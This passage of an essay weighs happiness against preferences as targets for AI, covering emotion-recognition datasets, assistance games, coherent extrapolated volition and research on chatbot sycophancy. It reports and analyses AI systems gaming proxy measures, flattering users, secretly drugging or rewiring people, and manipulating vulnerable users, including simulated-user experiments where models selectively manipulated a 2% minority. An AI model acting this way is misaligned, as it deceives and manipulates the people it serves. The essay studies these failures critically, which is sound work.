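Hibbard's first design measured happiness from faces, voices and body language, which has the advantage of not requiring surveys. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. They asked whether expressions are reliable, meaning that people usually make them when they have the emotion, and specific, meaning that people rarely make them otherwise. In the studies they reviewed, angry people scowled only about 30% of the time, which is more often than chance but means that most anger comes without a scowl. People also scowl when they are concentrating. Expressions varied between situations and cultures too. Much of the older evidence came from asking people to match posed photographs to a short list of emotion words, which makes faces seem easier to read than they are.

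Faces may still be useful evidence of happiness, despite the review's findings. A system that also uses the person's voice, information about them and what has just happened could do much better than one that uses only the mouth. Even a weak sign can be useful as long as nobody is trying to produce it. Suppose a man is happy 60% of the time, and smiles in 30% of his happy moments and 10% of the others. When he smiles, the chance that he is happy is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. Then his employer installs a camera system that rewards smiling, and he learns to smile 90% of the time whatever he feels. The chance that he is happy when he smiles falls to 60%, the same as his overall rate of happiness, so his smile no longer helps to show whether he is happy.

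People who work in shops and restaurants already know how to smile without being happy. A better recogniser could learn to detect forced smiles, but the machine would then score higher by teaching people to fake them more convincingly.

### Wanting, liking and symmetry

Measuring pleasure in the brain, rather than from reports or faces, requires looking beyond dopamine, the obvious candidate, as the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades showing. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward systems. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without feeding tubes, but they licked their lips as before when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food but showed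 no more sign of enjoying it.

Berridge concluded that wanting and liking are separate processes. Dopamine drives wanting, while liking seems to depend more on opioids and related chemicals in a few small "hotspots" in the brain, one of which has a volume of about a cubic millimetre in a rat. People with addictions can want a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

The rats that press a lever for brain stimulation until they collapse may be in bliss, or they may just be unable to stop wanting the next press. In the 1960s and 70s the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in the brains of patients, including a young man who pressed his button many hundreds of times in a session and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath reported that the man felt pleasure. Berridge has pointed out that the descriptions show little sign of intense pleasure, and that the stimulation may mostly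 have made the man want to press the button again. A machine that measured happiness by dopamine activity could therefore score very well by causing widespread craving instead of pleasure.

Measuring the hotspots would be better. But researchers know that they are pleasure hotspots only because stimulating them makes rats lick their lips more, and in people they would have to check any brain signal against self-reports. A brain measure would therefore have the same flaws as the facial expressions or reports used to calibrate it, though it might still be harder to fake.

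Some people close to Pearce have tried to avoid calibration by working out what pleasure is. In *Principia Qualia* (2016), Michael Edward Johnson, who later co-founded the Qualia Research Institute, assumes that for every experience there is a mathematical object with exactly the same structure. His symmetry theory of valence (how good or bad an experience feels) holds that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. If that were true, one could in principle calculate how happy someone is without asking her, and the same method would work for a bat or an alien.

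The evidence for the theory is mostly suggestive. Many people find musical notes pleasant together when their frequencies form simple ratios, such as 3:2, and the combined wave of these notes repeats more regularly than that of clashing notes. Johnson's colleague Andrés Gómez-Emilsson proposed testing the theory by breaking brain activity down into its natural frequencies, as one would with a chord, and checking whether more harmonious combinations go with better moods. When Johnson posted an introduction to the theory on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, critics with training in neuroscience asked what exactly he would measure and what result would prove him wrong.

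That is a fair complaint, because nobody knows how to find the mathematical object for even one experience. Without it, symmetry in a brain scan is only a stand-in for the symmetry of that object. Brain activity in a generalised seizure is very regular, yet the patient is usually unconscious. Johnson can reply that where there is no experience, there is no object whose symmetry could make the experience pleasant. But then the theory can't be tested on scans until somebody has a theory of which brain activity is conscious. A single steady tone is also more regular than a symphony, but few people prefer it. Johnson suggests that boredom evolved to stop animals from settling into simple, pleasant states. He might be right, but this makes the theory even harder to test.

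A machine that used the theory as its target would probably produce utilitronium, because it would find the most symmetrical experiences and create as many of them as it could. A classical utilitarian should welcome this if the theory is true, but if it is false, the machine would fill the galaxy with symmetrical patterns that feel nothing.

### Models that predict how people feel

The remaining approach is to let a machine learn from many examples which situations people find pleasant. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a collection of tests called ETHICS, including one on utilitarianism. Workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked each pair by how pleasant the scenarios would be for the person in them. In one pair, someone bites into an apple that turns out to be sour, or into a laundry detergent capsule. In another, someone learns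 on her birthday, or at her wedding, that she has cancer. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out those with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs.

The model gives each scenario *s* a number *U*(*s*). Training adjusts these numbers so that the probability the model gives to *s*₁ being more pleasant than *s*₂,

1 / (1 + e^(−(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂)))),

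is as high as possible whenever people ranked *s*₁ first. A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 to 95%.

Guessing gets half the pairs right. The best model of 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 81.9% right on the ordinary test and 67.4% on a harder one from which the researchers had removed easy clues. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples and had no special training, got 73.7% and 64.8%. Another model, RoBERTa-large, gave some odd scores. It rated winning $100,000 at 15.2, $101,000 at 14.9 and $101,101 at only 11.5, and it rated the death of everyone on Earth higher than being in a severe car accident.

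Today's language models are far more capable than the ones that produced these scores, and it would be surprising if one of them gave the smaller prize the higher score. But some of the trouble comes from scoring descriptions, whatever the model's size. RoBERTa-large scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7, so a machine trying to raise the score could gain 1.9 by changing the description without changing what is in the cup. A larger model would make this mistake less often, but a powerful optimiser would search for the descriptions that it still scored wrongly.

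The scores also have an arbitrary zero, as decision utilities do, so they don't separate good experiences from bad ones. The difference between two scores reflects how confidently one can predict which experience will be ranked higher, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone agrees that detergent is worse than a sour apple, and nearly everyone might agree that bad news is worse at a wedding than on a birthday. The rankings record both agreements in the same way, although the first gap is presumably much bigger. A machine that added up these scores to decide whom to help would be using confidence in a ranking as a measure of how intense the experiences are.

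Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, did something similar with video. They were partly worried about recommendation systems, which tend to maximise viewing time even when the videos make people envious or angry. For the first dataset, paid annotators watched 61,046 muted clips, averaging about 14 seconds, and chose the emotions they felt most strongly from a list of 27. About 13 people rated each clip. For the second dataset, annotators ranked 26,670 clips by how pleasant they were to watch. The researchers then retrained models built to recognise actions and objects, and found they could predict viewers' responses with "surprising reliability", though with room for improvement.

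Keeping 13 responses for each clip, instead of one label, was sensible because viewers disagree. One clip amused 79% of its annotators and gave 7% of them empathic pain. But the main test counts a prediction as correct if the model's top emotion is among the three strongest in the combined responses. A model whose top emotion is amusement gets full marks for that clip, even if it predicts no empathic pain at all. Mazeika and colleagues warn that their annotators may not represent other cultures, and discourage using the data in real products.

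Hendrycks and colleagues drew on an even narrower group, English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and told workers to rank the pleasantness scenarios as a typical American would. Their model therefore applies a typical American's tastes to everyone, including people who enjoy different things. Discarding the pairs on which people disagreed makes this worse, because those are the cases in which a machine most needs information about the particular person.

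More recent models have a similar weakness. In 2025 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked four leading language models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts about their lives. The models picked up broad patterns, such as the importance of health and income, but their predictions were less accurate for countries that were poorly represented in their training text. Giving them research findings from those countries helped but didn't close the gap. A machine that used such predictions to decide what would make people happy would make its worst mistakes about people who were already easy to overlook and who would have difficulty getting those mistakes corrected.

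A perfect predictor would remove these errors, but the designers would still have to decide which measure of happiness to raise. For example, it might correctly predict that a woman will say 6 when her phone buzzes at noon, 8 when she thinks about the week on Sunday, and 7 when she rates her life in a survey.

### Zero, intensity and duration

If the designers choose momentary feelings, as Kahneman did in 1999, they need to know which mood is neutral, and so counts as zero, before they can add the feelings up. Suppose a seriously ill man reports an average mood of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a treatment would give him another year like this one. On a hedonist view, that year is good for him if a neutral mood is 3 but bad for him if it is 5. In the second case, a machine that maximised his total happiness would withhold the treatment.

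Kahneman and colleagues support their proposed natural zero by comparing it with temperature. If you put one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one, after a while neither hand feels hot or cold, so different temperatures produce the same neutral feeling. Researchers can therefore label the middle of a scale "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" instead of leaving people to guess. This works well for most purposes, but less well for a woman who has had a constant ache for twenty years and calls it neutral. She may have adapted, like the hands in the pails, so that the ache no longer feels bad. Or it may still feel bad, and she has become so used to it that she has changed what she calls neutral. Her report would be the same in both cases. Finding a zero for life satisfaction is harder still, because being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with your life isn't the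 same as having a life that is only just worth living.

The designers also need an exchange rate between intensity and duration, such as how many minutes of pain at level 4 are as bad as one minute at level 8. If badness is proportional to the number, the answer is two. If it rises with the square of the number, the answer is four, because 8² = 64 and 4² = 16. A machine choosing between one minute at level 8 and three minutes at level 4 would pick level 8 on the first view and level 4 on the second. The patient would report the same 8 and 4 on either view, so a more accurate thermometer on her screen wouldn't settle which is right.

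Using averages instead of totals doesn't avoid the choice, because an average gives no weight to duration. A machine that maximised a woman's average mood would rank her dying after a superb year above her living through that year and thirty merely good ones.

One could ask people for the exchange rate. If asked after an experience, many would neglect its length, as the colonoscopy patients did, but Kahneman and colleagues say everyone agrees length matters once someone points it out. So the machine might describe the two pains and their durations in advance and ask the patient to choose. That seems the most reasonable way to set the rate, but it makes the measure of happiness depend on what people prefer.

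## Do preferences make a better target than happiness?

A machine that aims to give people what they want does not need its own way of weighing a short, sharp pain against a long, dull one, because it can go by which one the person would choose. Preferences are also easier to observe than feelings, since people show much of what they want through what they buy, avoid, say and vote for.

Preferences also cover things that a measure of happiness leaves out, including wishes that a pleasant illusion can't satisfy. Most people want their friends to be loyal, not just to seem loyal. Scientists want their theories to be true, parents save for grandchildren they may never meet, and many people say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine.

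Companies already train AI on preferences of a sort. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The chatbot learns to give answers that this second model scores highly. The second model usually uses the formula that Hendrycks and colleagues used for pleasantness, with "better answer" in place of "more pleasant". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most of them use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define.

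### Choices, statements and better-informed wishes

Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from a choice. The novelist writes most days, which suggests that she prefers writing to the alternatives. On bad days she cleans the oven instead, and a machine that watched her only then might infer that a clean oven matters a great deal to her. Her choices also give no evidence about options she has never had, such as the pill, if nobody has offered it to her.

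Stated preferences fill some of these gaps, since she can say that she wants to finish the book and wouldn't take the pill. But people can be wrong about their own motives. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe a patient whose brain hemispheres were disconnected. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to his right hemisphere, he got up and walked away. When they asked him why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. The hemisphere that produces speech had never received the instruction. The novelist might likewise say that she writes for the sake of art when she mainly wants to impress her sister.

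People's stated preferences can also conflict with what they reward. Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out in *Position* that people say they want AI to be accurate and honest, but tend to reward agreement more than correction when they rate its answers.

The novelist's idealised preferences depend on facts she doesn't know, such as whether the book will be any good, so she can't report those preferences. A machine would have to predict them, and nobody could check its prediction just by watching her or asking her now.

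### Staying unsure about what people want

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out unsure what they are and treats human behaviour as evidence. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had put this idea into mathematics as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also known as an assistance game. A person and a machine both receive the same reward,

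*R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_M; θ),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*_H and *a*_M are the human's and the machine's actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watched a man's morning routine might learn that coffee is rewarding and try to get some for itself. In an assistance game, the robot tries to get coffee for him. The man also has a reason to teach the robot, perhaps by exaggerating his actions to make his preferences obvious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that doing the task as well as possible isn't always the best way to teach it.

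Suppose a machine sees how miserable the novelist is and thinks there is a 70% chance that she would prefer to take the pill. Taking it is worth 10 to her if she would and −10 if she wouldn't, and going without is worth 0. The machine also needs a model of how reliably she chooses. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to

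e^(β*U*(*c*)).

Here *U*(*c*) is the option's expected utility, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 0.22, the novelist picks the option she prefers about 90% of the time.

Slipping her the pill has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Offering it and respecting her answer has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 6, so the machine asks. If she says no, the probability that she would prefer the pill falls to 21%, and the machine has no reason to insist. The result changes as the machine becomes more confident that she would prefer the pill.

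| Machine's confidence that she prefers the pill | Slip it to her | Offer it and respect her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 |

When the machine is more than 90% confident, it relies on its own estimate over her answer, because she makes mistakes 10% of the time. Its uncertainty protects her only while it can still learn from her. One remedy is for the machine to learn that people also care about being asked. If being drugged in secret reduces the value to her by 5, whatever else she wants, then secretly giving her the pill is worth only 4.8 even at 99% confidence, so the machine asks her.

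Behaviour alone can't settle what someone prefers, however. Reversing the signs of both β and *U* leaves e^(β*U*) unchanged, so someone who reliably picks what she wants behaves exactly like someone with the opposite wants who reliably picks what she doesn't want. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such absurd readings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest having the machine assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a slow decision counts as better evidence than a hurried one. That seems right, but the designers have to supply this assumption because the machine can't learn it from choices alone.

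### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, relies on idealised preferences. An AI would predict what humanity would want if we had grown up further together and if, in the words Muehlhauser and Helm quote, "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B goes against his request but gets him what he wants. Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons for the AI to be cautious. Its predictions may vary widely (he calls this "spread"), or a person's extrapolated wishes may contradict each other ("muddle"). A conclusion may also be so far from a person's present thinking that she couldn't easily follow how she would reach it. He wanted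 disagreement to block an action more easily than agreement could authorise one.

The phrase about the people we wished we were includes wishes about what we want. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. The novelist may wish that she enjoyed writing. If so, her extrapolated self might reject both the pill and two more years of misery, and ask for help enjoying the work.

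Muehlhauser and Helm favour this family of theories because it would let moral progress continue after someone builds the AI, and because reflection may remove contradictions from what people want. They also think reflection may make people's desires more alike. They suggest that the desires of a Christian and a Muslim might converge to some degree if both learned that their gods don't exist. But the two could still disagree about almost everything else.

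They admit that nobody knows which method of extrapolation to use, or whether it would lead to a single answer. The order in which someone learns things might matter, even if they end up with the same information. If the novelist first imagines the finished book on a shop table, she may become so attached to it that the two years seem worthwhile, but if she imagines the two years first, she may never warm to the book.

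Muehlhauser and Helm hope that neuroscience will help researchers find a consistent utility function behind people's inconsistent choices. The brain seems to have a deliberate system for valuing options and a simpler one that repeats whatever worked before. If the inconsistencies come mostly from the simpler system, the deliberate one might contain such a function. This is speculative, and on reflection people don't always side with their deliberate judgements. Someone may be glad that habit kept her visiting her mother when careful planning would have kept her at work.

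### Finding preferences in physics

Assistance games and coherent extrapolated volition both assume that the machine knows whose preferences to look for. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to avoid that assumption. He models the world as a cellular automaton, a set of cells whose states change together according to a fixed rule. Some patterns of cells may be people and others rocks, but the rule does not distinguish between them.

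For each pattern, or structure, he asks which goal would best explain it, using Bayes' theorem:

P(*u* | *str*@*i*) = P(*str*@*i* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*str*@*i*).

- *str*@*i* means that the structure *str* exists at time step *i*.
- *u* is a possible utility function, which gives a number to every possible history of the world.
- P(*str*@*i* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would put this structure there.
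- P(*u*) is how plausible the goal is to begin with. Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals a higher probability.
- P(*str*@*i*) is the probability of choosing the structure averaged over all goals, which makes the results add up to 1.
- P(*u* | *str*@*i*) is the result, and measures how far *u* counts as the structure's own goal.

Suppose there are only two possible goals: keeping a room at 20°C and not caring about anything. The first has a prior probability of 1% and the second 99%. A chooser who wanted a warm room would pick a certain thermostat one time in ten. One who didn't care would pick at random from a thousand objects. The probability that the thermostat has the goal of a warm room is 0.01 × 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 50%. For a rock, the probability would be close to zero, because a rock is a poor way to heat a room. The same reasoning explains why structures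 that increase disorder don't count as having that goal, since almost any structure would increase disorder.

The structure's welfare in a history *h* is the sum, over all utility functions, of P(*u* | *str*@*i*) × *u*(*h*). If a warm room scores 1 and not caring always scores 0, the thermostat's welfare is about 0.5. Oesterheld then adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step:

Σᵢ Σ_*str*@*i* Σ_*u* P(*u* | *str*@*i*) *u*(*h*).

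Because each moment of a person's life counts separately, her past wishes count too. Suppose the novelist has wanted to finish the book for five years and has forty left to live, and each year of a satisfied wish is worth 1. If she takes the pill, her wishes are satisfied only in the forty later years, for a total of 40. If she finishes the book and stays glad of it, her wish from the five earlier years is satisfied too, for a total of 45. So finishing the book would be better than taking a pill that left her only as satisfied as the book would.

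But the sum also includes every structure that ever comes into existence. A machine that maximised it would have a reason to fill the world with simple devices whose preferences are already satisfied, such as thermostats in warm rooms. This is the preference theorist's version of utilitronium, and the devices needn't feel anything. Oesterheld doesn't require consciousness because he thinks it is very hard to define in physical terms, but he worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Overlapping structures are also a problem. The novelist without one of her hairs is a separate structure with much the same goals, so the formula counts her many times.

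Oesterheld also acknowledges that no computer could calculate his formula, which needs complete information about the world, and that its infinite sums may have no definite value. He sets aside the problem of comparing different people's utilities. The formula is still useful because it shows how many choices people skip over when they say a machine should "satisfy preferences".

### Which preferences should count?

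People's wants often shrink to fit what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and didn't seem angry about it. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor.

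A machine that learned from complaints would have sent doctors to the widowers and left the women without water. Idealised preferences handle Nussbaum's case fairly well, because the women wanted clean water once they knew more. But information may not undo every adaptation, and some adaptations are good. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching isn't deceiving herself. Elster thought it mattered how the change came about. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, but someone can also deliberately work at wanting what is within reach. By that test, a novelist who chose the pill knowing what it would do would differ from one whose machine slowly reduced her ambition. The distinction is sensible, but a machine would need to know a preference's history to apply it. Switching to happiness wouldn't avoid the problem, since people's moods adapt to deprivation too.

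Parfit's example of the stranger is a reason to count only preferences about one's own life, but behaviour doesn't show which preferences those are. A man who gives $50 to a flood appeal may want to help the victims, to feel generous, or both. A preference theorist could reply that a machine can serve his wish without deciding whether it benefits him. This reply works as long as nobody also treats the machine's score as a measure of how well his life is going.

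Sometimes a person prefers neither of two options but doesn't find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between them, even if moving came with an extra $100. If she found the options equally good, the $100 would make her prefer moving. No utility function can represent her preferences. If staying and moving both get a 5 because she prefers neither, moving with the extra $100 must get more than 5, because she prefers more money to less. But then she would have to prefer moving with the $100 to staying, and she doesn't.

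Defenders of complete preferences reply that such gaps make people easy to exploit. She might swap the new country with the $100 for the democracy, then swap the democracy for the new country without the $100, and so lose the money and get nothing in return. But she can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second swap. A machine could represent the gap by giving each option a range of values, then explain the choice to her and let her make it.

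People also make up preferences on the spot. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers said the first plan would certainly save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they said 400 people would certainly die under the same plan, only 22% chose it. A machine that picks the wording can therefore influence the preference it is supposed to discover.

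### Changing the person instead of the world

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that neither pleasure nor satisfied desire is a safe goal for a very powerful machine that takes its goal literally. A machine with the goal of pleasure could operate on people's brains so that they got the greatest possible pleasure from something easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground. One with the goal of satisfying desires could make people want only to lie on the ground. This would be easier than building a utopia, partly because people's preferences are inconsistent, so no world can satisfy them all. Different people's desires also conflict, as when two runners want to win the same race, but they wouldn't conflict if everyone wanted only to lie down.

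The argument succeeds against a machine that counts whatever desires people end up with. If the machine counts the desires people have now, rewiring people satisfies almost none of those desires. A pure hedonist can't make the same reply, because hedonism implies that the rewiring was good for people if they really feel wonderful afterward. I think this is the best argument for preferences over happiness, but counting present desires has problems too.

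Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze these drawbacks in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, θ stands for everything about a person that affects how she rates events, including her beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the state of the world. Different versions of her then rate the same event differently, and often no course of action is best by all of their ratings.

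In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates every further exposure 100. An AI that maximises the total of his ratings at each moment gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it converts him. An AI that uses only his starting preferences would leave him alone. But if Bob was already a believer when the AI learned his preferences, it would convert him again whenever he stopped believing.

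Satisfying people's starting preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he will hate it and score every step at −10. An AI that uses his starting preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Unlike Derek, the novelist still wants the book even though she hates writing it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such an AI and find problems with all of them.

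| What the AI aims for | Main problem |
|---|---|
| High ratings at each moment from the person as she is then | Changing her can pay off |
| A high rating of everything from the person she ends up as | Her earlier objections don't count at all |
| High ratings from the person she was at the start | It can lock in her old preferences |
| High ratings from the selves she would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping her improve on those selves |
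| High ratings at each moment, with her preferences changing only as they would have without the AI | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| A high rating for the next step only | Clickbait can still pay off |
| High ratings by one privileged set of preferences, such as idealised ones | Somebody has to choose the set |
| An outcome that none of her possible selves rates below the AI doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

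Hibbard's correction, which takes ratings from people as they are now, belongs in the third row, and coherent extrapolated volition in the seventh.

Making an AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, an AI that maximises a person's ratings at each moment will influence her if it plans far enough ahead and the influence raises her long-run average rating. But a short-sighted AI will choose clickbait, which gets attention now but reduces trust later.

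They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other without a theory of which self to serve. A friend could encourage the novelist to keep writing, or suggest that she stop, without doing anything most people would call manipulation. But the friend doesn't search through thousands of ways to change her mind for the one that works best. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that we can't tell whether a system respects people or shapes what they want just by checking that it satisfies their expressed preferences.

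### What happens when chatbots learn from approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

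Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy". In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

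Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and short conversations with these chatbots made them more extreme and more certain in their views. They also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased.

There is similar evidence from ordinary use. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion. The ratings can't show what happened to those users later, so Cheng's experiments are better evidence of actual effects.

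A chatbot can also learn to flatter selectively. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest.

These results count against using immediate approval, a very crude kind of preference, as a target. Many of Cheng's participants would presumably rather keep a friend than win an argument, and a machine that acted on this preference would have answered differently. The results do not favour happiness either, at least as measured from moment to moment, since flattery usually feels good.

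### Beyond preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They reject the claims that people roughly maximise a utility function and that any rational agent must do so. They also deny that an AI should simply satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of everyone.

One of their main arguments is that preferences come from values and reasons, which a ranking leaves out. Two readers may both prefer the third draft of the novelist's book to the second, one because it is funnier and the other because it is shorter. A machine that has only their rankings can't predict which of them would like a long and very funny fourth draft.

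They propose giving each AI system standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether it would improve their own lives. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include admitting when it is unsure what someone wants, leaving hard choices to them, letting their values change without manipulating them, and refusing to harm others. Such an assistant could help the novelist with a difficult chapter and tell her honestly if the book was failing, without having to work out whether the pill would make her life go better.

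Several later papers build on this proposal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) uses it to argue that a role's standards may sometimes override a person's preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that current training methods don't update their evidence after developers collect it, so a deployed model follows people's preferences as they were at that time. Written standards can also go out of date, but people can at least read them and argue about them.

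Kazeev and Phan also reject preferences as the target, but they don't trust negotiation either. They argue that if many of the negotiators tolerate bribery, the result may endorse it. They would train AI to be competent, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They judge competence by results, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers, because approval rewards answers that merely sound right.

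Kazeev and Phan notice that judging by results creates a danger, since a machine may find that lying produces good ones. It could tell the novelist that a mediocre draft is brilliant so that she keeps going, or that a promising one is hopeless so that she stops suffering. They therefore require the machine to be honest, however good the results of a lie would be.

A preference theorist can reply that both proposals still depend on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over the use of their work. One possible justification they give is that everyone would prefer this policy on reflection. In Kazeev and Phan's scheme, the user's goal determines which results count. If the novelist wants to finish her book, a competent assistant helps her do that, but if she mainly wants to stop being miserable, it might tell her about the pill.

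## Can a machine pursue people's well-being without paternalism?

Whether a machine is paternalistic depends on how it treats people who don't want what it thinks is good for them. An assistant that tells the novelist about the pill leaves the decision to her, while one that stirs it into her coffee decides for her. The second is paternalistic even if both assistants have the same view of what is good for her and that view is correct.

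Drugging the coffee is plainly paternalism. Gerald Dworkin describes a harder case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism*. A father doubts that his daughter can handle money, so he leaves her share to a sibling to spend on her behalf. She had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear whether he has interfered with her liberty.

A chatbot that puts less effort into helping with the novelist's book, so that she will give up and feel better, is in much the same position as the father. But if it tells her that a good chapter is hopeless, it lies to her for her own good, which Dworkin counts as a clear case of interference. Chatbots mostly act through words, so they are more likely to be paternalistic by lying or leaving things out than by using force.

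### Correcting a mistake or replacing a goal

In an example of Mill's, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back only until she found out whether he knew about the damage, and would let him cross if he knew and still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism. He thought others may step in when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, to give her information or point out a flaw in her reasoning, but must respect the voluntary choice she then makes.

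Dworkin also separates mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A weak paternalist would make someone who cares more about safety than convenience wear a seat belt, because going without one defeats that person's own purpose. A strong paternalist would also make a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in his hair to safety wear a helmet, on the grounds that his preference is mistaken.

Suppose the novelist takes stimulants to write all night, believing they speed up the book when they are slowing it down. A weak paternalist might take them away. Slipping her the pill is strong paternalism, because it makes her give up the book on the theory that contentment is worth more. It also goes further than the helmet law, which the motorcyclist can still resent and campaign against, because the pill will make the novelist grateful. Her gratitude is no evidence that the machine was right to drug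 her, since the pill would produce it either way.

### Who defines, who measures, who decides, who can refuse

Someone who calls a machine paternalistic may be objecting to its definition of a good life, to how it measures people's lives against that definition, to its power to decide what to do about the result, or to people's inability to refuse. These objections are easy to confuse. A dentist's patient usually lets the profession define a healthy tooth and lets an X-ray measure the decay, but the dentist isn't being paternalistic, because the patient decides whether to have the filling and can leave.

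Hibbard's first design let people define well-being, but the machine decided what to do and nobody could refuse. By contrast, a fitness app may apply one crude idea of health to millions of users and do little harm, because they can delete it.

The power to refuse therefore gives people some protection against bad definitions and measurements. It works only if they know what the machine is doing and can live reasonably well after saying no. Someone who would lose her job for deleting the fitness app can't really refuse it.

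### Would you plug in?

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, was arguing about what makes a life good. In his original version, people float in a tank and live through two years of experiences chosen from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. He thought people want to do things and to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They may also want contact with something deeper than a man-made reality. Nozick then imagined a "transformation machine" that would give people whatever character they wanted, and a "result machine" that would produce whatever results they would have produced in the world. What disturbed him most about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us".

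That last complaint also applies to machines that provide no illusions. An AI could write the novelist's book exactly as she would have and publish it under her name. The book and its readers would be real, but she wouldn't have written it.

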